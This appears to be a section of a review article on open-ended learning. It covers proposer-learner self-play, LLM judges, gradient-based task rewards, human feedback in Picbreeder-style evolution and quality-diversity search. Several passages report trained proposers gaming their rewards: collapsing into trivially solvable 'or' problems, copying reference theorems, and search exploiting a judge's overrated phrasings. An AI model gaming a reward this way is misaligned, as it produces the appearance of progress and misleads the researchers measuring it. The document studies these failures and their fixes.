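- relevance, from 0 (unrelated and trivial, or a copy of the theorem) to 5 (very useful for proving it)
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 (a single clear statement) to 4 (deeply nested or made of many unrelated parts)
- redundancy, which is 1 if the lemma has unnecessary premises and 0 if not

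A complexity rating of 3 or 4 sets the score to zero, however relevant the lemma is. For the remaining lemmas, the score is

judge's score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

which gives a maximum of 8. The system multiplies this score by a difficulty reward similar to Absolute Zero's. The difficulty reward is 1 minus the success rate, but it is zero if the learner never solves the lemma or if the lemma is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

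The invented example below compares two lemmas, assuming that neither is in the easiest 30%.

| | Clean lemma | Messy lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 3 |
| Complexity | 0 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 |
| Judge's score | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| Attempts solved | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Difficulty reward | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Difficulty reward × judge's score | 5.25 | about 2.6 |

On difficulty alone, the messy lemma gets a higher reward than the clean one, 0.875 compared with 0.75. With the judge's score included, the clean lemma's reward is twice the messy lemma's. The system then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and trains the proposer more strongly on lemmas with higher rewards. If the lowest reward in the batch is zero, training still reinforces the messy lemma, but half as strongly as the clean one.

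The reward is the product of the two numbers, so it is zero if either one is zero. A proposer that copies the unproved theorem, for example, usually gets no reward because the learner fails every attempt at the copy. The judge's score, however, is a sum of ratings, so tidiness can make up for irrelevance. A tidy lemma with no connection to the theorem scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the same as a directly useful lemma with a moderately complex conclusion and a redundant premise.

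The judge affects only the proposer's training. If the learner solves a poorly rated lemma in one attempt out of eight, it still trains on that proof. Filtering the learner's tasks directly with a judge would take effect sooner, but Bailey and colleagues didn't test this.

### The collapse into "or" problems

The full system did better than reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems alone. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems proved at least once and used it to estimate where progress would level off. The estimated level was 7% higher for the full system. The full system also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, but by then it had produced about twice as many outputs (8 million against 4 million).

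They then removed the judge's score and trained the proposer on difficulty alone. After about 4 million outputs, the proposer began writing many more lemmas that the learner could train on, but most had long conclusions made of statements joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of conclusions in the original theorems have this form. Without the judge, the share rose above 80%, and at one point the paper describes it as close to 100%. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the judge, both measures stayed close to those of the original theorems.

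The difficulty reward probably favours such problems because an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true. In the invented example "n² + n is even, or n is prime, or n + 7 is a perfect square", the first part always holds, so the learner only has to notice this and ignore the other parts. If it does this in one attempt out of eight, the problem gets a reward of 0.875, even though the only difficulty is finding the easy part.

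The number of trainable tasks is therefore a misleading sign of progress. The proposer without the judge produced more trainable tasks than the full system, but the learner trained on them proved fewer of the original theorems.

### How much the judge helped

The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-point gap is about 53 of the 3,323 theorems.

To test how stable these estimates are, Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data. The ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap between the two ceilings is only slightly larger. If both ceilings are uncertain by 1.1 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 1.6 points (1.1 × √2), as much as the gap. Removing the last 30% of the full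 system's data also lowered its ceiling by 1.6%. Refitting doesn't measure how much the results would change if the whole experiment were repeated, and each version appears to have been run only once.

In the measured results, which don't depend on the fitted curve, the full system led at every point in training. But the count is cumulative, so an early lead tends to persist. The lead also began before the collapse into "or" problems, so the collapse can't explain all of it. The judge's relevance rating may have helped from the start, or the full system may have had a luckier run.

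Two further versions help to separate the judge's contribution from that of the other parts.

| Version | Proposer sees the unproved theorem | Proposer is trained | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No judge | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than training on the theorems alone, worse than both versions above |
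| Unconditioned proposer | No | Yes | No | No better than training on the theorems alone |

The unconditioned proposer received a fixed prompt to write any "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem. After training on difficulty alone, it wrote plenty of hard problems, but they didn't help the learner prove more of the target theorems. OMNI-EPIC's proposer was also instructed to be interesting, but it wasn't trained towards a different goal.

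This version had no judge, so the fair comparison is with the "no judge" version. The two differ only in whether the proposer is given the theorem it should help with, and that difference accounts for more than half of the full system's advantage. The judge adds a smaller improvement.

The frozen proposer's problems never became degenerate, but the learner soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote and ran short of new ones. Even the proposer that collapsed into "or" problems led to better results than the frozen one. Bailey and colleagues' experiment therefore supports training the proposer more clearly than it supports using a judge to score its problems.

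The learner's training matters too. When the learner was trained with CISPO, a different reinforcement learning method, its answers became so repetitive that it solved most problems on every attempt or on none. Almost every difficulty reward was then zero, and so was its product with the judge's score. The system did no better than CISPO without a proposer.

### Human feedback through the rubric

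The judge is a language model, but people shaped its standards. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the problems the proposer was writing, noted what was wrong with them, and changed the judge's prompt to give such problems low scores. They repeated this several times and report that the details of the prompt greatly affect the problems the proposer writes. The final prompt gives conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses as an example of high complexity.

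The experiment therefore shows that a judge can suppress a fault that people already saw and described. It doesn't test whether the judge would recognise a new one. The evidence of collapse also overlaps with the judge's instructions, since the researchers counted "or" conclusions and measured length, and the prompt told the judge to penalise complicated conclusions. The number of theorems proved is a more independent measure, and the difference on it was small.

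Bailey and colleagues present the results as evidence that language models can assess whether a smaller problem is useful for reaching a goal, but a simpler control would have helped test this. A few lines of code could count the "or" clauses in a conclusion and set the reward to zero if there were too many. If that worked as well as the judge, the benefit would come from the researchers' diagnosis and not from the model's ability to assess usefulness.

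At first, only 54.7% of the judge's responses had the right format, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,048 responses from GPT-4.1 mini. Those responses also contained ratings, so the judge may have learned some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement along with the format.

People can also be wrong about which tasks are bad. In Absolute Zero, some proposed programs contained variables that revealed the answer, and others had comments that explained what the code did. Zhao and colleagues removed the variables in one experiment and the comments in another, expecting this to improve the tasks. The learner's performance fell both times. The researchers suggest that the hints had made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, and that the learner still had to reason even when the answer was visible.

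Bailey and colleagues kept the judge frozen during training. They expect this to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kinds of lemma that help will change as the learner improves. They propose training the judge on the learner's results, for instance to rate highly the lemmas that soon led to a proof of the theorem. They found that the learner trained on more of a theorem's lemmas as it came closer to proving the theorem. But an improving learner will solve more lemmas anyway, so this doesn't show that the lemmas caused the later success.

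### Measuring usefulness instead of judging it

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the judge's opinion with a calculation. Any problem with a known solution has a gradient, which describes how changing each of the learner's parameters would affect its error on that problem. CompassPlay calculates one gradient for the proposed task and another for reference problems that represent what the learner should get better at. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step on the task should also improve performance on the reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

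The theorem-proving experiment used the same 3,323 theorems and the same starting model as Self-Guided Self-Play, and included that system's reward (the judge's score multiplied by difficulty) as a baseline. Unlike in Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer saw theorems that the learner had already proved instead of ones it had yet to prove. Each method had a single run.

After 150 rounds, the learner had proved 2,031 theorems with CompassPlay's best reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward alone. The paper plots the judge-based reward among the baselines but doesn't give its total, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the judge helps. The gain in speed was clearer. CompassPlay reached the difficulty reward's final total in 93 rounds and used 40% fewer GPU-hours.

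The experiment also produced a different kind of collapse, in which the proposer copied the theorem in its prompt. That proved theorem was the reference problem for the new task, so copying it was the easiest way to match its gradient. At round 39, 77.5% of the eligible tasks were exact copies of their source theorem apart from changed names and spacing, and by round 75, 96% were near-copies. Copying wasn't rewarded in Self-Guided Self-Play because the learner couldn't yet prove the theorems in the prompt. In this experiment it could, so copies earned a reward.

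The researchers fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct words and symbols that appear in both statements divided by the number that appear in either. The reward is then about 0.1 for a near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and J = 0.9, and 0.28 for a new statement with a cosine of 0.4 and J = 0.3. The share of renamed copies fell to about 1%. The fix didn't need a judge, but people still had to notice the copying and write the rule.

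Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the learner proved 13.6 more theorems with the combined reward than with difficulty alone, and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone. Surprisingly, the version that mostly copied also beat difficulty alone, by 3.1 theorems, even though tasks that repeat known theorems should teach the learner very little. If such tasks work almost as well as the others, the number of theorems proved may not depend much on task quality, at least at this stage of training. Differences of a few theorems between single runs may also be due to chance.

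The coding experiments are stronger evidence because the two main methods had three runs each. The experiments used Absolute Zero's tasks, with the gradient of 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference. Average accuracy with CompassPlay was 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The mathematics gap is smaller than the standard deviation among CompassPlay's three runs. CompassPlay also takes time to calculate gradients, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, its lead was about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

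A more direct way to measure a task's usefulness is to train a copy of the learner on it and see what improves. SOAR, a method by Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues, does this for groups of tasks. The CompassPlay paper tested its own version of SOAR, which needed 16 small training runs at every step. This version used more computing time than CompassPlay and ended with lower accuracy, but the paper reports only one run and had to change several details of the original method.

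### Rejecting invalid tasks before scoring them

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, use a yes-or-no check where Self-Guided Self-Play uses a graded score. They warn that a proposer rewarded for difficulty can write tasks that are impossible or badly defined, since a learner will fail at those too. Their reward is

reward = validity × (1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|)

where validity is 1 for a sound task and 0 for any other. A valid task solved in half of the attempts earns 1, and a valid task solved in 70% of them earns 0.6. An invalid task earns nothing, however well its difficulty suits the learner.

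The proposer works from a library of "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and small checking programs for particular kinds of task. The system adds new skills, revises skills that lead to invalid tasks, and retires those that have become too easy. The proposer uses skills to write about half of the training tasks and writes the rest without them.

One group of experiments trained models to make tool calls, which are correctly formatted requests to other software. To be valid, a task had to follow the required format and pass the skill's checks. The learner also answered each task ten times, and its most common answer had to match the proposer's.

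The last condition filters out many tasks with wrong answers, but it also rejects any correct task on which the learner usually makes the same mistake, even though such a task could be especially worth practising. It still accepts a wrong answer when the proposer and the learner both make the same mistake, which is plausible because they start as the same model.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the full method raised average accuracy on tool calls from 60.2% to 66.7%. Ordinary self-play, which had no skill library and only filtered out bad tasks afterwards, reached 64.1%. With Ministral-3-8B, the full method gained 42.9 points and ordinary self-play gained 0.1. Huang and colleagues explain that this model initially failed to follow the required formats and couldn't write valid tasks without help. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the format. The main ablations change the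 library or freeze part of the system, but none removes only the validity check, so the check's separate contribution is unknown.

### Whether to train the proposer at all

A proposer that never changes can't learn to exploit its reward. The table compares average accuracy, in per cent, with and without proposer training.

| Experiment | Proposer trained | Proposer not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, coding and mathematics | 46.8 | 45.4 |
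| *CompassPlay*, Absolute Zero's reward, coding | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| *CompassPlay*, Absolute Zero's reward, mathematics | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, tool calls | 66.7 | 64.6 |

The gains were at most about two points, and there were none in mathematics. In the first three comparisons, the proposer and learner were the same model, so the "untrained" proposer still changed as the learner improved. Only the tool-call experiment kept the proposer fixed. Zhao and colleagues found that other choices mattered more. When they stopped showing the proposer examples of past tasks, accuracy fell by 3 points, about twice the loss from not training it.

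These runs are also fairly short. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the collapse appeared only after about 4 million outputs, and Bailey and colleagues say that the training runs in most earlier work were too short to reveal it. A short experiment could therefore miss both the full benefit of training a proposer and the damage from a flawed reward.

### Results that depend on automatic checking

Most of these results come from fields where a computer can check the answers. Python checks them in Absolute Zero and in CompassPlay's coding experiments, and the Lean compiler checks them in both theorem-proving experiments. *Skill Self-Play* also includes logic puzzles, which a program checks against fixed rules. Accuracy on the puzzles rose by 1 to 12 points, depending on the model. The tool-call results are less reliable because the learner's own answers partly determine which tasks are valid.

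Automatic checking keeps the learner from training on wrong answers, but it can't show whether a task was worth setting. Lean accepted correct proofs of the convoluted "or" problems just as it accepted proofs of useful lemmas. Lean also makes the proposer's job easier, as Bailey and colleagues point out. The proposer only has to write a statement, whereas a task for a robot would also need an environment and a way to measure success.

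Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, have no automatic check. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a language model as judge because the judge's ability limits what the learner can achieve and the learner can exploit the judge's preferences, for instance for long answers. Instead, a proposer writes a question and a hint. The proposer's reward measures how much less likely the learner's original answer becomes once the learner has the hint. The learner then trains to prefer answers written with the hint to answers written without it.

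A proposer could inflate this reward too, by writing very long hints or repeating one successful question, so the researchers added a penalty for each. Suppose a hint lowers the probability of each word in the original answer from 0.5 to 0.4. The basic reward is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, about 0.22. If the hint is 400 characters long, the length penalty is 0.06, and if a quarter of the questions in the batch are close variants of this one, the repetition penalty is 0.25. The total is about −0.09, so training discourages the question.

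Even with these penalties, the reward measures only how much the hint changes the model's expectations. A misleading hint can also make the original answer much less likely, and the learner might then train to prefer a worse answer. The researchers prove a performance guarantee for a simplified version of the method. The guarantee is useful only if answers written with hints are usually better, and no automatic check can confirm that for open-ended questions.

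## People's choices and comparisons as the steering signal

People can choose between two pictures or two stories in seconds, even though no compiler can check whether either is good. Before language models could act as judges, researchers steered open-ended searches by having a person look at what the system had produced and pick what to build on next.

The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures together. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2008) presented it as a creative tool for people regardless of talent. A longer article by Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) covers the site's first three years. Visitors chose pictures rather than tasks, but they faced much the same decision as a judge of tasks, because they could pursue only a few of the countless pictures on offer.

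### How visitors bred pictures

A visitor sees 15 pictures and picks the ones they like. The program mutates and combines them to make the next 15, and the cycle repeats until the visitor publishes a picture. Anyone can then continue from that picture, which Secretan and colleagues call branching. The original stays on the site, so two people can take it in different directions.

A small network draws each picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour. It combines simple functions, such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. Evolution starts with very small networks and gradually adds parts, so later pictures can be more complicated.

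Branching mattered because one person working alone usually gets tired and stops after 10 to 20 generations. The average published picture on Picbreeder had evolved for about 20 generations in its own session but 151 in total, counting its ancestors. Only 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had evolved in 20 generations or fewer. Nobody had set a goal for the site as a whole, and by August 2010 its users had published more than 7,500 pictures through over 155,000 selections.

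### Searching for the same pictures directly

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find Picbreeder's pictures without people. They used six of the pictures as separate targets and replaced the visitor's choice with a formula that scored similarity to the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

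| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by looking at the pictures' ancestors. The Skull descends from pictures that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these because they liked them, but a search guided by similarity to the Skull would discard them, and a more accurate similarity score would make it discard them even faster. When the direct search did succeed, it built up the picture piece by piece and usually ended with a network two to four times as large as the original.

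The comparison is less even than the table suggests. The figure of 74 generations covers only the line that ended in the Skull and leaves out the selections that led elsewhere. Woolley and Stanley also chose their targets after visitors had found them. They acknowledge that a person trying to evolve the Skull from scratch would almost certainly fail too. The experiment therefore compares finding something interesting with finding one particular thing, which is much harder.

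Later work also narrowed the result. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) reproduced the Skull almost exactly using gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. Direct search can therefore reach the picture with a different method, but it needs a finished picture to copy, and an open-ended system doesn't have one.

The two skulls also differ in how easily someone could build on them. In the version that people evolved, changing a single weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. Similar changes to the version made by gradient descent destroy the skull.

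### Recognising a stepping stone

A stepping stone is a result or task whose main value lies in what it later makes possible. For example, the task "Place table" sounds dull to anyone who doesn't know that a player needs a table to make tools. Experts who rate research ideas before anyone has tried them can likewise underrate an idea because they don't know what it will make possible.

One reply, which Zhang and colleagues rely on, is that people only have to recognise that a stepping stone has promise, without knowing exactly where it leads. The Skull's history fits this reply, because the visitors who kept the dish and the doughnut weren't planning a skull. But the history of a success leaves out the pictures that looked promising and led nowhere. Nobody ever branched from at least half of the pictures published on Picbreeder.

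Picbreeder's ratings show roughly how often popular pictures come from other popular pictures. About a tenth of the pictures counted as top-rated, meaning they had at least three ratings and an average rating of 3 or more. Top-rated pictures had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general. Since each picture has at most one parent, about 37% of the top-rated pictures came from top-rated parents. The rest came from less popular pictures or random starting points, which is why Secretan and colleagues recommend keeping every picture.

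Even the higher figure for top-rated pictures may mainly reflect more attempts to build on them, rather than raters' ability to recognise promise. The site displayed those pictures on its front page, and an average of 1.09 users branched from each one, compared with 0.27 for all pictures. The number of top-rated children per branching user was similar, at about 0.34 for top-rated pictures and 0.33 for pictures in general. This comparison is crude because one user can branch from a picture several times.

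### Choices on the way to a known goal

Woolley and Stanley (2012) ran a more controlled test in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in mazes full of dead ends. Novelty search, which rewards any behaviour unlike earlier ones, generated candidates, and people picked the promising ones. People could also breed their picks directly or ask for ordinary optimisation towards the exit. Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times.

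The table gives the average number of robot trials needed for a solution.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for getting closer to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

People made about 30 choices per solution, or one for every 230 trials. Including the time spent waiting for people to choose, finding a solution took five to seven minutes on average, roughly a third as long as with novelty search alone.

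The users could see the whole maze, which might explain their advantage. Woolley and Stanley therefore added the version that rewards the correct route, and people still beat it easily. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice details such as needless loops, which are hard to write into a reward. This is reasonable evidence that people can recognise promise when they know the destination, but weaker evidence about how well they can choose tasks when nobody knows what the resulting skills will be for.

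*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) uses human feedback for a similar purpose in a method called HuGE. The system repeats these steps:

1. It draws a goal for the learner.
2. A model trained on human feedback, called the goal selector, picks a promising place to explore from among the situations the learner has already reached.
3. The learner heads for that place and then acts at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new.
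4. The system relabels the attempt, treating what the learner actually reached as if it had been the goal, and trains the learner on the result.
5. People give feedback on the new data, and the system retrains the goal selector.

Relabelling turns a failed attempt into a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended up. It also limits the damage from bad feedback. The goal selector decides where the learner explores, but its scores aren't used to train the learner, so a mistaken judgement may waste an attempt without directly rewarding the wrong behaviour. By contrast, a proposer trained on a judge's score is also trained on the judge's errors.

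HuGE still needs a goal, so a bad judgement eventually shows up as a failure to reach it. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) is closer to an open-ended choice. It builds on skill discovery, in which a learner develops many distinguishable behaviours without being told which ones to learn. Unrestricted skill discovery looks for differences everywhere, including in behaviour nobody wants. This method learns a reward from human preferences, and the algorithm chooses which distinct skills to develop only within situations where that reward is high.

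To improve the region, the system collects more behaviour from the areas that already score highly, and people label it. This requires fewer labels, but the system could miss a valuable skill in an area it has hardly visited, because neither the learner nor the raters would have much reason to explore that area. People can also judge which behaviours are alike, and quality-diversity search can use those judgements as descriptors.

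### Open-Endedness with Human Feedback

To keep a judge like OMNI's reliable once a system optimises against it, Zhang and colleagues proposed Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. The judge starts as a pretrained language model. People evaluate its verdicts on tasks, and developers fine-tune it on those evaluations, repeating the process as needed. Besides correcting errors, the evaluations could adapt the judge to a specialised field or teach it about skills it initially misunderstood.

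Zhang and colleagues proposed this as future work. Bailey and colleagues followed a similar cycle by hand when they read their proposer's problems and rewrote the judge's prompt, but they didn't train the judge on people's ratings.

The proposal borrows from reinforcement learning experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip. People can easily recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to define. Judging whether a task is worth learning is harder, because the task's value depends on what the learner already knows and what the task will lead to.

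Raters would need information about the learner, such as its recent successes and failures, as well as the task description. In OMNI's synonym test, for example, GPT-3 mistakenly labelled "gather wood" boring, and raters who didn't know that the learner had no prior knowledge of language would have reinforced that mistake.

They would also need to see some tasks the judge rejected. If people review only accepted tasks, they can correct the judge when it is too generous but not when it is too strict.

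### The cost of asking people

Suppose a system has 10,000 candidate tasks and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Judging every task once takes about 83 hours, and getting three opinions on each takes 250 hours. Comparisons can take even longer. At 30 seconds per comparison, matching each task against ten others requires 50,000 comparisons and about 417 hours. Comparing every possible pair would take one person more than 47 years without a break.

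The work is also never finished, because a task that was new to the learner last week may be trivial today.

A learned scorer reduces the time people spend judging tasks by predicting most of their judgments. People might label 1,000 tasks in a little over 8 hours, leaving a model to score the other 9,000. Suppose 900 of those 9,000 are worthwhile and the model is right about 90% of each kind of task. It accepts 810 worthwhile tasks, but also 810 of the 8,100 worthless ones. Half of the accepted tasks are then a waste of training, because worthless tasks were nine times as common as worthwhile ones.

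Selective querying sends people only the cases where their answer is likely to matter most, such as the 1,000 tasks closest to the cut-off. This takes about 8 more hours and corrects many borderline errors, but it misses errors the scorer makes with high confidence. For example, if the scorer has learned to associate long descriptions with interesting tasks, it may score a long, dull task so far above the cut-off that no one reviews it.

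Random checks can find some of these errors, but rare ones are easy to miss. In this example, the scorer rejects 7,380 tasks, of which 90 are worthwhile. A random sample of 200 rejected tasks would contain two or three worthwhile ones on average, and about one sample in twelve would contain none. The checks add less than two hours, for a total of about 18 hours instead of 83.

The maze experiment saved labour differently, by having people choose between candidates at a few important points while an algorithm did the rest. This works best when people can easily take in the candidates at a glance, as they can with a path drawn across a maze. The likely effect of training on a task is usually harder to see.

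### Replacing Picbreeder's visitors with a model

Using a model instead of people removes the cost of human labelling. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reads images and text, choose the pictures. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. They fixed the session length because the model otherwise tended to publish quickly and stop.

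They measured how closely the pictures matched the names of 1,824 everyday objects, how much the pictures varied, and how much their captions varied. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to objects | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
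| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Gemini was good at producing recognisable objects, but its pictures were hardly more varied than those from random choice. It repeatedly branched from the same favourites and often published dozens of small variations on one form. In one family tree, people went from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car. Gemini reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused even more narrowly on perfecting particular forms.

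The model's ratings could reinforce its narrow preferences. In one run shown on the project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), every picture on the top-rated leaderboard showed the lid of a drinks can from above and had a perfect score of 5.

Giving the model a different written personality in each session increased variety, making the captions slightly more varied than those from the human archive. But 10% to 20% of the pictures in these runs were dense, unreadable patterns that rarely appeared under other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to images designed to fool a neural network. Since a model also wrote the captions, some of the measured variety may come from different descriptions of pictures that people would see as noise.

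The comparison includes only one human-made archive, which volunteers built over about eight years. Earle and colleagues also recommend studies in which people judge the results, because all three scores rely on AI models.

### Whose preferences count

Picbreeder's archive reflects the taste of a small group. The ten most productive users, about 2% of those registered, published more than half of the top-rated pictures. One person published over 2,500 pictures, roughly a third of the total. Top-rated pictures averaged only four or five ratings each. A task selector trained on such data would learn mainly what a few enthusiasts enjoy.

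Recruiting more raters broadens the group but exposes disagreements. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, pooled visitors' votes to choose the parents of each new generation of pictures. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed 25 generations. Secretan and colleagues point out that voters could not coordinate, so they could cancel out one another's choices, and that averaging can produce a picture nobody particularly likes.

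The Bradley-Terry model can do the same to tasks. Suppose half of the raters prefer logic puzzles to sorting blocks 70% of the time, and sorting blocks to building shelters 80% of the time. The other half prefer building shelters to sorting blocks 70% of the time, and sorting blocks to logic puzzles 80% of the time. When the system pools their answers, sorting blocks beats each of the other tasks 55% of the time and gets the highest score, although it is neither group's favourite. Puzzles and shelters tie, as they would if every rater were indifferent between them.

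Picbreeder avoided this problem by letting each person follow a separate branch. An open-ended learning system could likewise keep a separate score for each group of raters. Storing another picture takes very few resources, but training on one task leaves less time for the others, so someone still has to decide how much training time each group's preferences should get.

Agents with different preferences can also become isolated from one another. When Earle and colleagues used only ten artificial personalities, each tended to stay with its own kind of picture. One, instructed to look for the dry red of terracotta clay, filled part of the archive with nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent was unlikely to find its own kind of picture among the 100 on offer and probably had to build on another agent's. The researchers think this may explain the greater variety, though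 they have not yet confirmed it.

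## Quality-diversity search with human and AI feedback

When Gemini replaced Picbreeder's visitors, it often published dozens of small variations on one form. Quality-diversity search guards against this by sorting solutions into kinds and keeping the best of each kind. Researchers have used language models and human comparisons to score solutions and decide which ones count as different. Most of their experiments collected texts, images or robot behaviours, but a system called ACES collects programming puzzles, which are tasks that a learner could train on.

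### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses one or more descriptors, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into bands. The bands form a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of solution. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

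1. It picks a stored solution at random.
2. It changes the solution slightly to make a new one.
3. It measures the new solution's quality and descriptors, which determine its cell.
4. It stores the new solution if the cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the current occupant, which it then replaces.

The invented grid below sorts programming tasks by what the program works on and how long it is. Each number is the quality score, from 0 to 1, of the task in that cell.

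| | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Files | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Network | 0.4 | empty |

The search compares each new task only with others of its own kind. Suppose it finds a short text task that scores 0.7. It discards the task because the one already in that cell scores 0.8. A long text task that also scores 0.7 replaces one that scores 0.5. A long network task that scores only 0.2 is kept because its cell is empty.

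The usual measure of progress, the quality-diversity score, adds up the best score in every cell and counts an empty cell as zero. In the example, it rises from 3.0 to 3.4. A search that found a hundred short text tasks with perfect scores would score only 1, because they would all be in the same cell.

### A language model as writer, scorer and sorter

A program can measure a robot's height, but nobody has a good formula for a story's genre, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to measure such qualities. One model reads a few stored texts and writes a similar one, which another model then evaluates. To score quality, the second model answers whether the text is good or on topic, and the score depends on the probability it gives "yes" relative to "no". For opinions sorted by sentiment, the relative probabilities of "positive"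 and "negative" determine which of 20 cells the text goes in.

The researchers made the cells narrower near the two ends of the scale because equal steps in the model's confidence didn't correspond to equal changes in how the texts read to people.

The main experiments used two kinds of writing. One was opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, sorted by sentiment. The other was short stories about a spy and a politician, sorted from romance to horror, from happy to tragic endings, or by both at once. Each method had five runs of 2,000 rounds. Bradley and colleagues compared their method with four simpler ones:

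- a fixed prompt containing three hand-written examples
- the same prompt with the examples in a different order each time
- a random search that added every new text to its pool of examples
- a search for quality alone, which kept the 100 highest-scoring texts whatever their kind

The full method had the highest quality-diversity score in every domain. However, as with OMNI-EPIC's progress measure, the score relied on the same kind of AI feedback as the search.

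Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, therefore rated 140 texts without knowing which method produced each one. Two people rated each text for quality from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category, such as romance, horror or neither. The table shows the results for 15 texts per method. The human quality-diversity score rises with both the quality of the texts and the number of categories people found among them.

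| Method | Human quality-diversity score | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.1 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.696 | 3.5 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.3 |
| Quality alone | 0.650 | 3.5 |
| Quality-diversity through AI feedback | 0.772 | 3.9 |

The full method did no better in human evaluations than sending the same prompt 2,000 times. The researchers took only five texts from each archive, all from widely spaced cells, so a method that filled only half of its cells could still supply five varied texts. This result doesn't contradict the finding that the full method filled more cells, but it doesn't confirm that people would notice the benefit.

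Without the three hand-written examples, the method's AI-based score was similar, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the average human quality rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2. A researcher who looked only at the AI scores might have dropped the examples to save effort.

In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five forms and five tones and rated each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible total was 250. After 200 rounds, the full method scored 130, compared with 76 for writing poems with no guidance and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one seed poem. It still left some cells empty, such as those for limericks. Naming a random form and tone in each rewriting request helped, but asking for a new poem of a random form and tone worked about as well. Evolving earlier texts may therefore add little when a model can already write what the user asks for.

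### Where AI scores and human ratings part

In the human study, texts with higher AI scores generally got higher ratings from people. But among texts with AI scores between 0.995 and 1, the scores no longer tracked human ratings. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found features or phrasings that the model overrated, which is a form of overoptimisation.

This is a practical problem because, late in a run, a text that scores 0.999 still replaces one that scores 0.996, although nothing in the human study suggests it is better. The archive can therefore keep changing, and its total score can keep rising, after real improvement has stopped.

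A simpler scorer failed more obviously. The researchers replaced the language model's answers with scores from an embedding model, which measured how similar each text was to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the phrase itself.

The AI model was more reliable at sorting texts than at comparing the best ones. It chose the same category as a given person 73% of the time, which is how often two people agreed with each other. When two people agreed on a category other than neutral, the model matched them 95% of the time.

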